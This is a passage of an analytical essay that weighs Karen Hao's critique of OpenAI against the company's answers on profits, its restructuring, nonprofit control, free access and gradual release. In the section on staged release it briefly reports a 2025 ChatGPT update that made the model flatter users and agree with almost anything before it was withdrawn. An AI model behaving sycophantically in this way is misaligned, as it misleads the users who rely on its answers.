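Hao told 裴 that the benefits of generative AI go mostly to those at the top. The companies have certainly done well. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI in May 2026, more than at any other large technology company. But users also gain when prices fall this fast, and anyone can now use the Riemann proof for free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put adoption of generative AI at nearly 53 percent, a level it reached faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

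The critics make a stronger point when they argue that these gains don't go to the people who are harmed. Okinyi gets no particular benefit from a cheaper chatbot, and a new theorem about prime numbers doesn't lower electricity bills for households in Ohio. This supports compensation and fair contracts, regardless of the models' size.

Hao also argues that the rush toward chatbots took resources from other research. Her clearest case is Baidu, which paused its work on AI for drug discovery and moved nearly all its chips to its chatbot, Ernie. She says Google's merger of DeepMind into its main AI laboratory also left fewer resources for work like AlphaFold. This example is weaker, because Google released a new AlphaFold in 2024, and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million for drug discovery the next year. Projects that never started could be the largest loss, but there is no good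 count of them.

### Was the race inevitable?

Hao wants above all to break the belief that AI had to develop this way. Mahale reports in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction* that Hao helped create the AI Resist List, which collects examples of communities holding the industry to account. OpenAI's leaders have an interest in keeping that belief alive, since nobody could blame them for how AI developed if it was inevitable.

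Work before GPT-3 suggests that large models would have been built without OpenAI. Researchers at Baidu reported in 2017 that error falls predictably as training data grows. Nvidia trained a language model with 8 billion parameters in 2019, Google trained one with 11 billion the same year, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. OpenAI then released the much larger GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

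The speed was more of a choice. Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public, and hurried only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without that release, companies might have spent several more years building large models at a pace that let utilities, regulators and neighbors keep up. They might also have built them more quietly, with less public argument about the results.

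Dessewffy describes scaling as a series of decisions that became constraints and came to look inevitable. He agrees with Hao that other kinds of AI are possible, but asks under what conditions they could become a real counterweight to the large companies. Te Hiku already faces this problem. It can transcribe its elders' speech with its own model, but if it wants a voice assistant that speaks Māori on everyone's phone, it will have to make a deal with Apple or Google.

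## How has OpenAI answered this line of criticism?

OpenAI's leaders have often defended building at scale, but seldom in reply to Hao. NPR asked the company for comment when it interviewed her on the day *Empire of AI* came out, but got no response (Inskeep, 2025). Readers have to piece together OpenAI's side from statements on other subjects, interviews with its leaders and an email that Altman wrote only for his staff.

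### OpenAI's dealings with Hao

In August 2019 OpenAI still wanted to explain itself to Hao. In a part of her book that MIT Technology Review excerpted in May 2025, she describes interviewing Brockman and Sutskever together and asking about the environmental impact of so much computing. Sutskever thought data centers and power stations would probably cover the entire surface of the Earth before long, because AGI would be "too useful to not exist". Hao suggested that OpenAI was gambling that AGI would arrive in time to undo warming the company might have made worse. Brockman cut in to say he wouldn't take that line of thought too far. He said that progress in AI was bigger than OpenAI, and that Microsoft's market value had risen by $10 billion on the day the two companies announced their deal. OpenAI still argues that the technology is coming anyway and that people evidently value it.

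After Hao's profile appeared in February 2020, Altman emailed the staff. He called the article "clearly bad", though not catastrophic, and accepted its main finding, that OpenAI's image differed from its reality, as "a fair criticism". He did not propose to change how the company worked, and he defended the restructuring and the tighter confidentiality as signs that OpenAI could adapt. He advised staff to ignore the article for a few weeks and then start stressing the company's commitment to its original principles. He also suggested describing its planned API, a paid service for using its models, "as a strategy for openness and benefit sharing". Altman considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and OpenAI was already investigating it.

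Altman's email to staff is the clearest answer OpenAI has given to the 2020 profile, though readers know it only from the pieces Hao quotes, and many chief executives would write something similar to calm their staff after bad press. Altman privately conceded that OpenAI's image did not match its practice, and his remedy was to adjust the image. The API opened that June and let outsiders use GPT-3, but they had to pay and could not see how the model worked, so it was a stretch to call this openness.

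OpenAI did not speak to Hao again for about three years. She told Mashable, in *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), that when she began the book, the company promised for months to cooperate but never did. It invited her to interview staff at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation.

In a 2025 post, before Hao's book was published, Altman wrote that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books, Keach Hagey's biography of him and a book on the company by the journalist Ashlee Vance, whom it had allowed behind the scenes and into meetings. He said no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things". He didn't name Hao or give an example of such twisting.

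OpenAI can choose which writers it lets in, and it had reason to expect a hostile book from Hao, but it kept talking to the press. Its leaders gave TIME extensive interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). It also entered the media business by buying a show, which it promised editorial independence. Fidji Simo, one of its top executives, explained at the time that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us." Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) took her words as a decent summary of what Hao's book is about.

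### The case for raising so much money

Altman made the main argument for OpenAI's structure in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published on 5 May, two weeks before Hao's book came out. The founders had expected to do research and had no products in mind. Then people wanted more of the technology than OpenAI could supply. Making it available to everyone "currently requires hundreds of billions of dollars", he wrote, and might eventually take trillions. Donors don't give on that scale, so OpenAI needed investors, and investors wanted shares.

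OpenAI's early finances support Altman. All the donations it raised as a nonprofit would have paid for little more than one training run of GPT-4. *OpenAI #10* (thezvi) quotes him as admitting that there were "some things about our original conception that didn't work at all", including the structure. In a July 2026 interview, summarized for Chinese readers in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), he said OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing it would need. He thought that, by rights, the company should not have survived 2019 and 2020, and Google should have won.

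Altman's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI could have built ChatGPT on donations, but it doesn't answer Hao, who asks whether anybody had to build at that scale. He works out what it costs to serve all of humanity with very large models, but OpenAI needed that much money only if it had to pursue that goal. Governments were also a possible source of money, besides donors and investors. European governments built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for roughly $5 billion. Public money on that scale could have paid for a GPT-4, though it would fall far short of what OpenAI plans to spend now.

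Altman's reason for dropping the limit on investors' profits is less convincing. In the letter he wrote that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But competition tends to hold profits down, and a cap that investors never reach costs them nothing. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had come to dominate, and then the excess would have gone to the nonprofit. The practical case for dropping it is stronger, because SoftBank had made part of its 2025 investment conditional on a new structure, and ordinary shares are much easier to sell to the public.

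### Does the nonprofit still control the company?

OpenAI answers the charge that it abandoned its charity by saying that the charity still controls the business and now holds a very valuable stake in it. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation can replace the directors of the business at any time, and that its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the October 2025 valuation, a rise of that size would make the company worth over $5 trillion. The warrant restores some of what the nonprofit gave up when the cap on investors' profits was removed, but OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant".

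Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called OpenAI's governance the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. He also said that talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware had led to several changes and left OpenAI better off. Critics such as the coalition of California nonprofits can take some credit for those changes. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the agreements with the two states gave the nonprofit a veto over new model releases, but questioned how effective the safeguards would be and whether the deal was fair.

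Largely the same people run the Foundation and the business. When the new structure took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the business's board. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board, and a second director was to do the same within a year. Directors who approved a product on one board would have to overrule themselves to stop it on the other. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had every legal power it needed, but it lost to employees and an investor who could leave, and the new structure does not take away their ability to do so.

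The OpenAI Foundation has real money to give, but it has been slow to spend it. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, which is under 1 percent of the value of its stake in OpenAI. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. The comparison is a little unfair for a first year, because that rule may not apply here and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

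Taylor's list of programs includes Alzheimer's research, open health data, children's safety, biosecurity and independent testing of AI models. Some of these could do a great deal of good, but none is aimed at the people who label data or live beside data centers, although the programs on jobs and communities might reach a few of them. If Hao is right that these people are the ones harmed, a cure for Alzheimer's would help them only in the way it helps everyone else.

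### Free access as an answer to the empire charge

Altman also concedes in his letter that in OpenAI's early days, many people around it thought AI should be only "in the hands of a few trusted people who could 'handle it'". Hao says much the same about the founders. Altman says the company has since chosen the opposite approach and wants to give everyone the tools, with wide freedom to use them. In the July 2026 interview, he called the struggle between AI authoritarianism and freedom the central one of the period, and warned against a small group of people or companies trying to control AI.

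Hao fears that, and she counts OpenAI among the companies. Altman's best evidence against her is who uses ChatGPT, which has had a free version since its launch. In a 2025 survey published by the research site DataReportal, about 42 percent of adult internet users in Kenya had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share in the world. OpenAI economists and a Harvard colleague reported in September 2025 that use was growing faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. Growth from a low base is easier, and one of those economists, Tom Cunningham, later left with complaints about advocacy in the team's work. But colonial companies did not usually give their main product away to the colonized, and Hao's comparison does not obviously account for a student in Nairobi who gets free tutoring.

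There are two replies to this. A free product can still be part of a business, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. More importantly, using something doesn't give people a say in it. Altman offers people choices about how ChatGPT behaves, but he doesn't offer the residents of Saline Township a vote on the data center or novelists a veto over the training data. He mostly means wide access when he speaks of democratic AI, while Hao means shared control, so they can both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether OpenAI is democratic.

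### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's other general defense is that releasing AI gradually is safer. In a February 2023 essay on planning for AGI, Altman argued that a sudden leap from weak AI to AGI would be dangerous because people can't prepare for a technology they have never seen. In his view, releasing a series of gradually stronger models lets the public, companies and governments find out what goes wrong while the stakes are low, and lets the developer learn from those mistakes before it builds the next model.

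The argument has had some success. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI law contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added detailed rules after ChatGPT came out, and these took effect in August 2025. Legislators would probably have paid less attention to a model that stayed in a laboratory. OpenAI has also caught its own errors by releasing models to the public. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Users complained, and three days after the release the company began to withdraw the update. It later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because other tests looked good.

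Small steps help people adapt only if there is enough time between them. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, while the European rules took more than two and a half years. ChatGPT's release also pushed Google into a race, leaving everyone less time to adapt. So the argument supports gradual release better than it supports OpenAI's actual pace. Altman seemed to accept part of this in September 2026, when he told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). The August training halt suggests that he meant it.

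### What OpenAI disputes and what it concedes

| Charge | OpenAI's answer | How much it conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Its image did not match its practice in 2020 | Altman called this fair, in an internal email | The main point, in private |
| It threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity | Altman apologized but denied having known | The policy, but not his part in it |
| It stopped publishing its methods and models | It cited competition and safety, and Altman later regretted its stance on open release | Part of the charge |
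| Kenyan labelers had poor pay and support | It said Sama was responsible and denied setting targets | Little, though it did not deny the pay figures |
| Altman misled the board | Taylor said worries about safety had not caused the dismissal | Little |
| The superalignment team never got its promised computing power | Altman and Brockman thanked its leader and gave no figures | Nothing |
| AI companies behave like empires | Altman accused unnamed people of twisting things | Nothing |

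At an event in India in February 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the worry about ChatGPT's water use "totally fake" but said concern about AI's total energy consumption was fair.

OpenAI has rarely denied specific events in Hao's reporting, but has more often disputed who was responsible for them or what they meant. It has conceded most when others had already published the documents, as with the exit agreements. Altman became more forthcoming after The New Yorker's investigation in April 2026. He wrote that he was "not proud of handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", according to AIChief's *Sam Altman hits back at incendiary New Yorker amid home attack*, and apologized to people he had hurt. He blamed the drama between AI companies on a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", which is fairly close to Hao's account of how rival empires drive one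 another on.

OpenAI's silence isn't an admission that the criticism is correct. Companies ignore many accusations, including false ones, because a denial would spread them or because lawyers advise against it, and OpenAI was facing Musk's lawsuit for most of this period. It would also be odd for OpenAI to correct Hao's figures on Cerrillos, since the data center was Google's. Still, Masley found the book's worst errors with only public documents and some arithmetic. OpenAI had the internal records to check the chapters about itself, and it has not publicly identified a comparable mistake in them.

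### How OpenAI's absence affects the book

Hao told Cadwalladr that losing access had taught her to report without the company's cooperation. She had about 90 sources from OpenAI, which is a lot for a company that had about 770 employees when its board dismissed Altman, but they aren't a random sample. People who talk to a journalist against their employer's wishes are more likely to be unhappy, and those who lost an argument have more reason to describe it than those who won.

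Documents make up for some of this. A Slack message can show what Altman told a team, no matter who passed it on, but not what he was thinking. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, he may have lied to Murati or misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. Hao doesn't have his explanation, and the book's case that he manipulated people depends on many episodes like this.

Hagey's biography is the best available check on Hao's book, because Altman cooperated with it and could give his version of events. The two books share many sources, and Transformer found that Hao's corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's. They differ more in their judgments. The Economist, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, noted that Hagey explains some of Altman's behavior by a dislike of conflict and by Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Altman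 did not dispute the events, but his cooperation seems to have led Hagey to interpret them more kindly.

OpenAI's absence matters less for the chapters on Kenya, Chile and Colombia, where Hao could speak to the people affected. Those chapters lack evidence of what executives in San Francisco knew, which supervised interviews with staff might not have provided.
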